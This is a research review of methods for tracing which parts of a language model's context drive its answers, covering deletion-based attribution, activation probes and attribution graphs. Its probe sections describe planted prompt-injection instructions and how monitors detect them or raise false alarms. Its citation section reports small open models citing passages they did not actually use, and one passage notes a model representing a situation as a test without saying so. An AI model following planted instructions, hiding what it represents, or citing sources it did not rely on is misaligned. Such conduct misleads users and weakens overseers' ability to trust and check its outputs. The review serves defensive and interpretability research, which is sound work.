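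In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for copies of the answer in long documents with charts and tables, using questions for which earlier annotators had marked where the answer was. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had another passage or chart elsewhere in the document that stated the same fact. For financial reports, it was 14 of 26 questions. They then took questions with copies that a model had answered correctly, and covered first the marked location and then every location they had found. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads page images, still answered 86% of these questions correctly after the first step but only 31% after the second. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers were still right after the first step but wrong after the second. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the figures are rough, but the effect is large.

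Deleting both copies of the fact shows that the answer depended on it. Yuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which copy the model used, and no combination of deletions can.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because 20 passages have over a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore limits the exact calculation to small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids running the model on every subset by scoring how well each source supports each key point in an answer and counting only the best source for each point. The Shapley values are then quick to compute, but they divide up support for the answer among the sources and don't measure what changed the model's output.

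### Long contexts and small budgets

TracLLM reduces the number of model runs needed for attribution by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it splits them into eight groups of 25, estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the best five groups and cuts each in half. It repeats this until each group is a single passage, which takes six rounds and never involves more than ten groups at once. The number of model runs grows logarithmically with the number of passages, whereas estimating a Shapley value for each passage directly makes it grow linearly.

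Wang, Zou and colleagues also average only the largest increases, for example the top 20%, because a passage that completes an argument raises the probability a lot in some orders and not at all in others. In both columns of the table above, this would move A's score from 0.4 towards 0.8. Important passages become easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Finally, they run the search with several scoring methods and keep each passage's highest score.

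The TracLLM paper tests the method on attacks, where the malicious passages are known. One test inserted an instruction at five places in documents of about 11,000 words, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. Another added five false texts per question to a search collection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the share of each method's selected passages that were malicious, and the time per output.

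| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds | False texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 24% | 33 |
| Shapley, by random sampling | 68% | 456 | 82% | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 72% | 411 | 83% | 180 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 89% | 144 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 87% | 2 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected with five copies of the same attack. More surprisingly, the method in the last row nearly equalled TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. It gives the model one passage at a time as its whole context and records the probability of the answer, which worked here because each planted text was enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. It would fail on the two statements about Alice, Bob and Charlie, since neither leads to the answer alone. These results are therefore good evidence that TracLLM beats the other methods that compare combinations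 of passages, but weak evidence that most attacks need such a method.

Another way to save runs is to choose the deletions more carefully. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the best slot machines with a limited number of coins. The method also fits a linear model, but keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. In each round, it randomly draws a value for each passage from its range, runs the model on the passages with positive values, and uses the result to narrow the ranges. Passages that already look important are tested often, while uncertain ones are still tested sometimes because their drawn values vary widely.

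Pan and colleagues report that the bandit method needs up to 30% fewer model runs for the same quality. The advantage is greatest when runs are scarce. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, they deleted the top-scoring sentence and measured the fall in the answer's average log-probability per token. With 20 runs, the fall was 0.50 for the bandit method and 0.27 for SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values. With 100 runs, the two were almost equal, and SHAP was slightly better at finding the top five sentences (0.75 against 0.73). The bandit method needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some commercial providers don't release.

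Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the deletions once, in advance. Language models contain many attention heads, components that weight how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next one. Averaging these weights across heads is a popular shortcut for attribution, but in the ContextCite tests it worked well for Llama-3-8B and badly for Phi-3-mini. Some heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a footballer's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances of his three kicks, while others attended to apparently unrelated words.

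Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

score of passage i = sum over heads h of θₕ × (attention from the statement to passage i in head h)

AT2 learns its coefficients θ from 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 runs of the model, by choosing the values that best predict the results. After that, scoring the passages for a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with many deletions, and coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself. The method suits a developer who has to attribute thousands of answers, but it requires access to the model's internals. Its scores still predict the effect of deletions linearly, so a score for one of two copies needs the same care as before.

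### A small text that gives the same answer

A reader who wants to check an answer may find a few relevant sentences more useful than a score on every sentence. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists going through more than 3,500 cases to extract the names of police officers who used force. For a 35-page file, they need a few sentences to read. The paper's method, BLIP, searches for a minimal part of the text that leads the same model to an equivalent answer. Minimal means that removing any one sentence changes the answer.

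Removing one sentence at a time from the full text would find such a part, but on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP first divides the text into about 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It then either adds blocks from the top of the list until the answer reappears, or tries ever smaller portions of the list. Finally, it removes single sentences, working backwards from the end so that the computer can reuse its work on the unchanged beginning.

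Across seven datasets, Lin and colleagues used BLIP to find texts that always reproduced the answer, at a cost comparable to asking the original question. The perfect score follows from the design, because BLIP checks the answer before it accepts a text. The comparison with other methods is more informative. Selecting the 10% of a document most similar to the question reproduced the answer in only 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. BLIP also needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

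If passages A and B state the same fact, BLIP returns one and drops the other, though it can find the second by searching for further minimal texts. Finding a passage this way shows that it is enough to produce the answer, but the model may have relied on the other one when it read the full document. Some sufficient texts are also useless as evidence. For example, if the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone gives the right answer.

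### What deletion does to the prompt

Every method above depends on how the model behaves with a damaged context, and deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. The shortened context then contains a false statement, and a drop in the answer's probability may reflect that error rather than the loss of Charlie's address. Deleting whole paragraphs causes fewer such errors but gives less precise scores. During training, AT2 leaves the text in place and blocks the model's attention to the chosen tokens, which avoids joining unrelated sentences but still leaves "he" without the name it refers to.

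The surrounding text matters even when the deletion is clean. Lin and colleagues took minimal texts and added other sentences chosen at random from the same documents. The answer changed about one time in ten, so a passage that is sufficient by itself may be insufficient in the full prompt.

Knowledge in the weights also complicates tracing, because a model may be able to answer correctly without the passage, as with the pandas page. Yuan and colleagues covered the only known location of a fact in a set of control questions, and the four models still correctly answered 11% to 33% of the questions they had got right before. The models may have known the answer, inferred it from the rest of the document or guessed. Running the model with no context helps to separate these cases. If the answer has probability 0.85 with no context and 0.90 with all of it, the Shapley values can add up to only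 0.05, and BLIP's search could end with no text at all.

### Written reasoning as an intermediate cause

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning becomes part of the context, so a passage can influence the answer through it. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and a model reads it and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the document, but it may find no source for the second, because it deletes the document and leaves "He was born in 1990" in place.

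In the supplier example, suppose model B writes a reasoning step, "this supplier may be insolvent", before it gives its rating. The step has probability 0.9 if A's summary mentions the unpaid debts and 0.2 if it doesn't. The rating is "high risk" with probability 0.8 after that step and 0.1 without it, whatever the summary contains. If an investigator deletes the sentence about debts but keeps the step, the rating doesn't change and the sentence scores zero. If the investigator lets B write new reasoning each time, the probability of a high rating is

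- with the sentence: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
- without the sentence: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The total effect is 0.49, all of it through the reasoning.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed AttriCoT to map such paths. It splits the prompt into units x₁ to x_S, and the reasoning and answer into units y₁ to y_T. Each output unit gets its own linear equation:

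log p(yₜ) ≈ cₜ + Σ αₛₜ × [xₛ is present] + Σ βᵣₜ × [yᵣ is present]

The second sum covers only output units before yₜ. Each α measures how much a piece of the prompt contributed to a step, and each β measures how much an earlier step contributed. AttriCoT deletes each unit once and records the change in every later unit during the same run, so a prompt of 10 units followed by 60 output units takes about 70 runs. For model B, AttriCoT would find a link from the sentence about debts to the reasoning step and another from that step to the rating, but no direct link from the sentence to the rating.

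To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units before each step and measured how much less probable the step became. They used four open reasoning models on five sets of problems in mathematics, science and logic. AttriCoT did better than the closest earlier method in nearly every case. On school mathematics problems, its results were 3% to 19% higher than those of the better version of that method. Asking a language model to rank the units gave much worse results.

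The scores also suggest when models use the prompt. The prompt's influence relative to that of earlier steps was high at the start of the reasoning, fell as the model built on its own steps, and rose again somewhere between the middle and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models may then be checking their answer against the question, but they haven't tested this.

AttriCoT keeps the original wording of the remaining steps, so its coefficients describe one particular piece of reasoning. Multiplying the links from the sentence to the step and from the step to the rating doesn't give the total effect of 0.49. Without the sentence about debts, model B might have written a different step that led to the same rating. To measure that, an investigator has to delete the sentence and generate new reasoning many times, which takes far more computation than finding the probability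 of existing text. The same problem arises in a long conversation, where an answer may depend on the model's own earlier reply. An investigator can apply attribution recursively, first to the answer and then to that reply.

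## What do a model's activations show about the input steering it?

Context attribution involves running a model again on altered text, often dozens of times. Using activations as evidence takes less computation, because the model already produces them as it processes a document, before it writes anything. Researchers have used them mostly to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or other document that a model will process. The hidden line on the supplier's site asking for a low risk rating is an example. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) notes that Anthropic runs activation probes for such instructions on tool results in many of its products. A probe can often detect a planted instruction in the context, but this doesn't show that the instruction changed what the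 model wrote.

### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a list of numbers h (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B). To read one property from the list, a linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability p:

z = w · h + b, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

To train the probe, researchers collect N examples and label each one y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it doesn't. A program then adjusts w and b to minimise

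loss = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

A positive example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe gives it 0.1. The language model's weights stay fixed. In use, a monitor computes p while the model processes its context and raises an alarm if p exceeds a threshold.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three documents with planted instructions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless documents score 0.6 and 0.2. The document with the instruction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so a probe can have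 a perfect AUROC and still be useless at a particular threshold. For example, if every document with a planted instruction scores 0.99 and every harmless document scores 0.98, a threshold of 0.5 flags them all.

### From single documents to agents

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in *Get my drift?* (2024), compares activations from before and after the model processes outside text. It records them once when the model has processed only the user's task and again when it has also processed the document, then takes the difference:

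Δ = h(task and document) − h(task)

An ordinary document gives the model material for the user's task, whereas a planted instruction adds another task. The researchers collected these differences in activations for clean and poisoned documents, varying the tasks, documents and instructions, and trained classifiers to separate the two groups. The subtraction removes much of what the user's request contributes, so the classifiers are less likely to learn something irrelevant about the request.

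An agent's context is messier, since it mixes many tool results and any of them may contain a planted instruction. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The models worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for banking, travel, Slack and office work. Dong and colleagues labeled each point just before an agent's reply as 1 if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whether or not the agent went on to follow it. They call this condition exposure.

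The researchers trained probes on eight combinations of application, attack and system prompt, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random, untrained weights. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test data. Probes on two models that had finished only the first phase of training, on general text, reached 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal doesn't depend on later safety training.

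A probe on Qwen3-8B also worked about as well on other models' transcripts as probes on those models did. This suggests that a small open model could screen text for a model whose activations are unavailable. But Qwen3-8B's activations can't show how another model processed an instruction, so if probes on the two models do about equally well, both are probably detecting that the instruction is present in the text.

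### Presence, recognition and influence

Suppose model A summarises the supplier's site with the hidden line in it. The line is present whatever A does. Researchers say that A recognises the line if its activations represent the line as suspicious. The line influences the output if A would have written a different summary without it. A monitor that detects the line shows only that it is present, while one that finds the concept of an attack in A's activations provides evidence that A recognised it.

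A model that recognises a planted instruction may still not respond safely. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received a planted instruction and the probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk but its next action did nothing to guard against it. In another 31%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. Probes were also less accurate at predicting whether an attack succeeded (AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891) than at detecting whether the model had been exposed to one (0.959 to 0.976).

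Knowing that an instruction is present can still be enough to prevent harm. When the probe's score passed 0.5, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning that directed it to guard against injected instructions. This cut the success rate of difficult attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn worked nearly as well against attacks, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 65.6% to 54.3%. When the passage was inserted based on the probe's score, the agent completed 69.1% of them.

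An attack can also fail and still influence the output. If A's summary warns that the supplier's site contains a hidden instruction, the attack has failed, but deleting the instruction would remove the warning. Studies of prompt injection normally count an attack as successful only if the model followed the instruction. This criterion is close to the rule Zhou and colleagues used for suggested answers, and narrower than counterfactual effect.

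### Five internal signals compared

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested whether internal signals track the presence of a planted instruction or its success. They gave two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, 2,000 prompts each, with every prompt containing a user's task and external text with a planted instruction. Another model judged that Qwen materially followed the planted instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569. They then measured how well each signal separated the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and how well it separated the unsuccessful attacks from the same harmless prompts.

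PIShield is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The exposure probe is from Dong and colleagues. Attention Tracker measures how far an attack shifts the attention of certain heads away from the user's task. The role-confusion score measures how strongly the external text resembles a system prompt, using probes trained to identify whether text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool.

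The Jacobian lens converts activations from the middle of a model into words for the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages gradients over many positions in text, and that some gradients are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their revised version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. Gupta and Tembey tested an adaptation of the original lens, with a probe fitted to its readings.

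The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

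PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and reject a blatant instruction, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but affect the response more. On this account, Attention Tracker does well on successful attacks because a model has to draw information from the planted text to follow it. A single AUROC for all attacks does not show this difference. PIShield had the highest overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.935, but it did less well than that on successful attacks.

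The comparison doesn't establish that any of these signals measures influence. Successful and unsuccessful attacks were different texts, so a signal may separate them by wording, length or type of attack. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had failed at first, and the researchers then strengthened them with extra wording. Some signals may easily detect that wording. The study also covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and it adapts several methods from other settings.

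Gupta and Tembey also cite *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tests the distinction more directly. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly on six models, but its score predicted which injections succeeded with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success averaged 0.953. A developer who wants to know which attacks are working would therefore do better to train the probe on success. That probe still only makes a prediction. To confirm that a particular instruction changed the output, the developer has to remove it and run the model again.

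### What the exposure probes had learned

Kale and Vishwanath found a problem with the negative examples researchers usually use to test exposure probes. These examples come from the same attacked runs as the positive ones, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. An injection tends to arrive at a predictable step and makes the tool result longer, so the two sets differ in more than the instruction.

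To see how much this matters, they trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool result, without using the text or the model's activations. On the standard test, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. Dong and colleagues had taken the small gap between training and test scores as a sign that their probes relied little on shortcuts, but the gap would also be small if the same shortcut worked on both the training and test data.

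Kale and Vishwanath therefore built closer comparisons. They paired each attack with the same moment from a run of the same task without the injection, called a clean twin. They also made look-alikes, which keep the attack's formatting but replace the attacker's request with a harmless notice. Another version contained a harmless instruction to a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they stripped the formatting from the attacks, leaving the request as plain text. They tested six open models on AgentDojo with two kinds of probe, one trained in the usual way and one whose training data also included clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks. The table shows the median share of cases that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

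| Test case | Standard, familiar applications | Improved, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Improved, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The standard probe detected something about the injections, ranking an attack above its clean twin with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, compared with 0.98 for the improved probe. But most of the standard probe's alarms at this threshold were responses to the moment in the conversation or to text that looked like an instruction. The improved probe also used a slightly different classifier, but that accounts for little of the change, since the same classifier trained on the standard data still flagged 59% of the clean twins and 95% of the look-alikes.

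False alarms create extra work because a monitor usually sends whatever it flags to a slower check, such as another language model. If 1% of tool results in familiar applications contain an attack, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of every million results, and at most about 3% of those would be real attacks. The improved probe would flag 74,000.

With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal results from the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and the standard probe caught 79%, though most of that gain came from the new classifier. In new applications, the improved probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When the researchers instead set the threshold using normal results from the new application, the standard probe did better, catching 87% against the improved probe's 74%. Better training data clearly reduces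 false alarms, but it doesn't reliably help the probe catch more attacks in an unfamiliar product.

Trained on the same improved data, a simple text classifier that uses only the words in the latest tool result distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. It was worse at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold didn't carry over to new applications, where it caught 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. So activations have some practical advantages for detecting an instruction, but much of the information they contain about its presence is also in the text.

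### Controls for a probe test

A sound test needs a baseline that doesn't use the model, to check whether the conversation's length or position alone could produce a high score. It also needs negative examples that match each positive one in everything but the property of interest. Kale and Vishwanath show that the match has to be close. Adding clean, matched examples to the standard training data reduced a probe's false alarms on new matched examples from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other moments reduced them only to 45%. The matched examples also have to vary in format. The improved probe had seen them in only one format, and it wrongly flagged 49% of those in two other formats, even in familiar applications.

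Probes can also use repeated names as a shortcut. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application, so a probe may partly learn to recognise an account number or email address. Testing on a new application removes this cue, and testing on a separate dataset removes more such cues. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 sets of harmful and harmless prompts and always tested the probe on a set left out of its training.

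Adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input, and reading the activations there, raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B, using the labels "malicious" and "benign" instead of A and B made little difference to the ranking. The instruction evidently makes malicious and benign prompts easier to separate, but this doesn't establish that the probe has found the model's concept of harm.

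Dong and colleagues have similar evidence about their own probes. They wrote 128 descriptions of what a probe might be detecting and had each model choose between two opposite statements for each description. They then compared the probabilities of the model's choices with the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" wasn't the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the description that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond.

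The threshold should come from data outside the test, and the results should include both the false alarms and the successful attacks caught at that threshold. An attacker who knows about a probe may try to defeat it. Dong and colleagues' probes remained accurate on attacks that another model had repeatedly rewritten, but the researchers selected rewrites that changed the agent's behaviour, not ones that lowered the probe's score. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test an attacker who tries to defeat the probe.

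### Following a passage through the model

A probe gives one score for everything the model has processed up to that point. In the supplier example, an alarm after all three pages doesn't show which sentence set it off or what that sentence changed in the summary. Researchers build attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, to trace the path from input to output inside the model.

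Investigators usually begin with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few of many thousands of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that tends to be active for one kind of text, such as stock advice or Roman numerals. Investigators then use a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input and the possible next tokens. Each edge is weighted by an estimate of how much one node contributed to another. They start at the output and follow the strongest edges back to the input.

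With separate features for every token, these graphs soon become too large to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. With 128 features at each of four layers, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens then has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. The weight of the edge from feature A to feature B is

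W(A→B) = a × (1/n) × Σ d · gₜ

where a is the strength of A in its turn, n is the number of tokens in that turn, and d is the direction in the activations that corresponds to A. The gradient gₜ gives the rate at which B would change if the activations at token t changed. The product d · gₜ is therefore the effect on B of a little more of A at that token, and the formula averages this over the turn and multiplies by how active A was.

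Der and colleagues tested whether such a graph points to the right part of a prompt. They wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt with a different instruction in each paragraph, and eight questions that each called for one of the instructions. For each question, they calculated the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution and compared it with that paragraph's share for a neutral request to write a few sentences. The relevant paragraph's share was higher for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" raised the share of the paragraph about showing the steps in mathematical problems from 6.2% to 7.0%, and a question about the model's name raised the identity paragraph's share from 20.2% to 22.0%.

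The relevant paragraph's share rose every time, but the increases are small compared with the differences between paragraphs. Even for the neutral request, the identity paragraph's share was three times the mathematics paragraph's, and it would probably still rank higher for the multiplication question. An investigator would need a suitable neutral request for comparison. The test doesn't show that the relevant paragraph's share rose more than any other, and the researchers didn't compare the shares with the effect of deleting each paragraph. Ordinary features gave almost the same increases, so the benefit of averaging here is a smaller graph.

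They tested the edges directly in 300 conversations by adding a small amount of the source feature to the activations and measuring the change in the target feature. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, the change almost always had the predicted sign. Its size also correlated with the edge weight, but the correlation was weaker for averaged features than for ordinary ones and declined as conversations grew longer.

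Averaging was more useful in a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing requests to producing repetitive text. Der and colleagues removed the weaker nodes and edges, leaving about 1,300 nodes, and picked out a path by hand. The path ran from the repetitive output back through a feature for attempts to override safety rules to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, the path went through "JSON" and names of chemical compounds. The contrast is striking, but it comes from one conversation.

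Edge weights rely on gradients, which describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose a feature adds 6 to a total z, which starts at zero, and the model then converts z into a value between 0 and 1 with the same curve a probe uses. Removing the feature lowers the result from 0.998 to 0.5, but the curve is almost flat at z = 6, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.015. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure as a practical weakness of gradient methods. Replacing the activations of each component in turn, on the other hand, needs a separate run for every component. The paper's method instead learns a ranking of the components. At each step it leaves a random number of the top-ranked components alone, replaces the rest mostly with values from a different input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. It scored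 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind an output, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. The ranking covers parts of the model, so an investigator still has to connect those parts to a passage in the prompt.

### Translating activations into text

A probe or a feature covers only the properties that someone has trained it on or managed to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes a set of activations, and another copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true or readable.

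Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers supported that reading with other methods. Such a description may help someone tracing an output choose which part of the context to delete first.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team explains why the company wants such tools in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Investigating misbehaviour also often requires finding which parts of the context drove a decision. The team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One priority is monitors that inspect activations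 directly. Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying them becomes more urgent as models' written reasoning reveals less.

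## Do a model's own citations name the sources it used?

The most familiar kind of attribution is a citation that the model writes itself, usually a bracketed number after a sentence. It takes only a few extra tokens, and anyone can check it by opening the source. But a model can write an answer it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to support it. Experiments from 2026 suggest that open models of up to 14 billion parameters do this regularly.

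### How a model produces a citation

Before the model answers, software numbers the passages in its context and adds an instruction to cite them. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, number every sentence, so the model can cite one sentence or a range. If r is a statement and e is the citation after it, the model samples one and then the other:

r from p(r | C, x, everything written so far)

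e from p(e | C, x, everything written so far, r)

The model generates the citation number in the same way as any other token, after it has written the statement. The activations from writing the statement are still available, so the citation could depend on where the statement came from. It could also depend on which passage most resembles the statement.

Other systems add citations after the model has written its answer, using a search engine or another model to match each sentence to documents. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because the matching step has no information about how the model produced the sentence.

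### Correct but unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one document in the context contains the answer, Berlin. The model may take the answer from that document. It may instead produce the answer from its training and cite the document because the two match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases, so checking whether the document supports the statement can't distinguish them.

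A test therefore has to change the input. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not change a citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give cited answers. They copied short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" from its answers into other documents and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. These raw rates don't show how often the model would have cited the document without the added phrase.

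### Moving a citation with four words

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes the four consecutive words with the most characters from one sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite. The passage it did cite stays in the context.
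3. The model answers again. The program finds the new sentence most similar to the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

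The control is a run without the four words, and the result is the difference between the two rates:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. The researchers chose a passage that the sentence didn't cite, and removing the added words restores the original prompt. Because the model always picks the most probable token, it then repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite the passage in that sentence. In another version, the researchers replaced one passage with a passage from an unrelated question. Without the added words, the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

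The control mattered most when the researchers added the words to a passage the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage. Without the added words, Qwen cited the passage every time, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. With them, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control.

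Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In that training, a program rewarded the agent when its final answer matched a known correct one. Khan and Bhuyan used about 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, HAGRID and QAMPARI, which draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth, which draws on other web pages. The table gives the attributable rate in the main version of the test.

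| Dataset | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the original model's rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI and about one in 35 on RAGTruth. They can't tell whether the lower rate on RAGTruth comes from the type of text or the longer answers.

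Training for correct answers didn't make citations more faithful, probably because an agent receives the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no clear difference from the original model, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth. *REFACT* (2026), which trains models to cite facts in their reasoning, also found that rewards for format and correct answers brought only modest, inconsistent gains.

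However, the agents had learned to search over several turns, and in this test they had to answer at once from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions in Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model. The result doesn't rule out a benefit when the agents do their own searching.

It's also not entirely clear what the one in seven measures. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage contained words from the claim, so Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited it because it was following that instruction. The test also measures how easily a citation moves, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. If a model knows about Ledger from training and cites the Ledger article both times, it passes the test with an unfaithful citation. And a citation that moves to the cartoon may originally have named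 the passage the model used.

### Changing the fact instead

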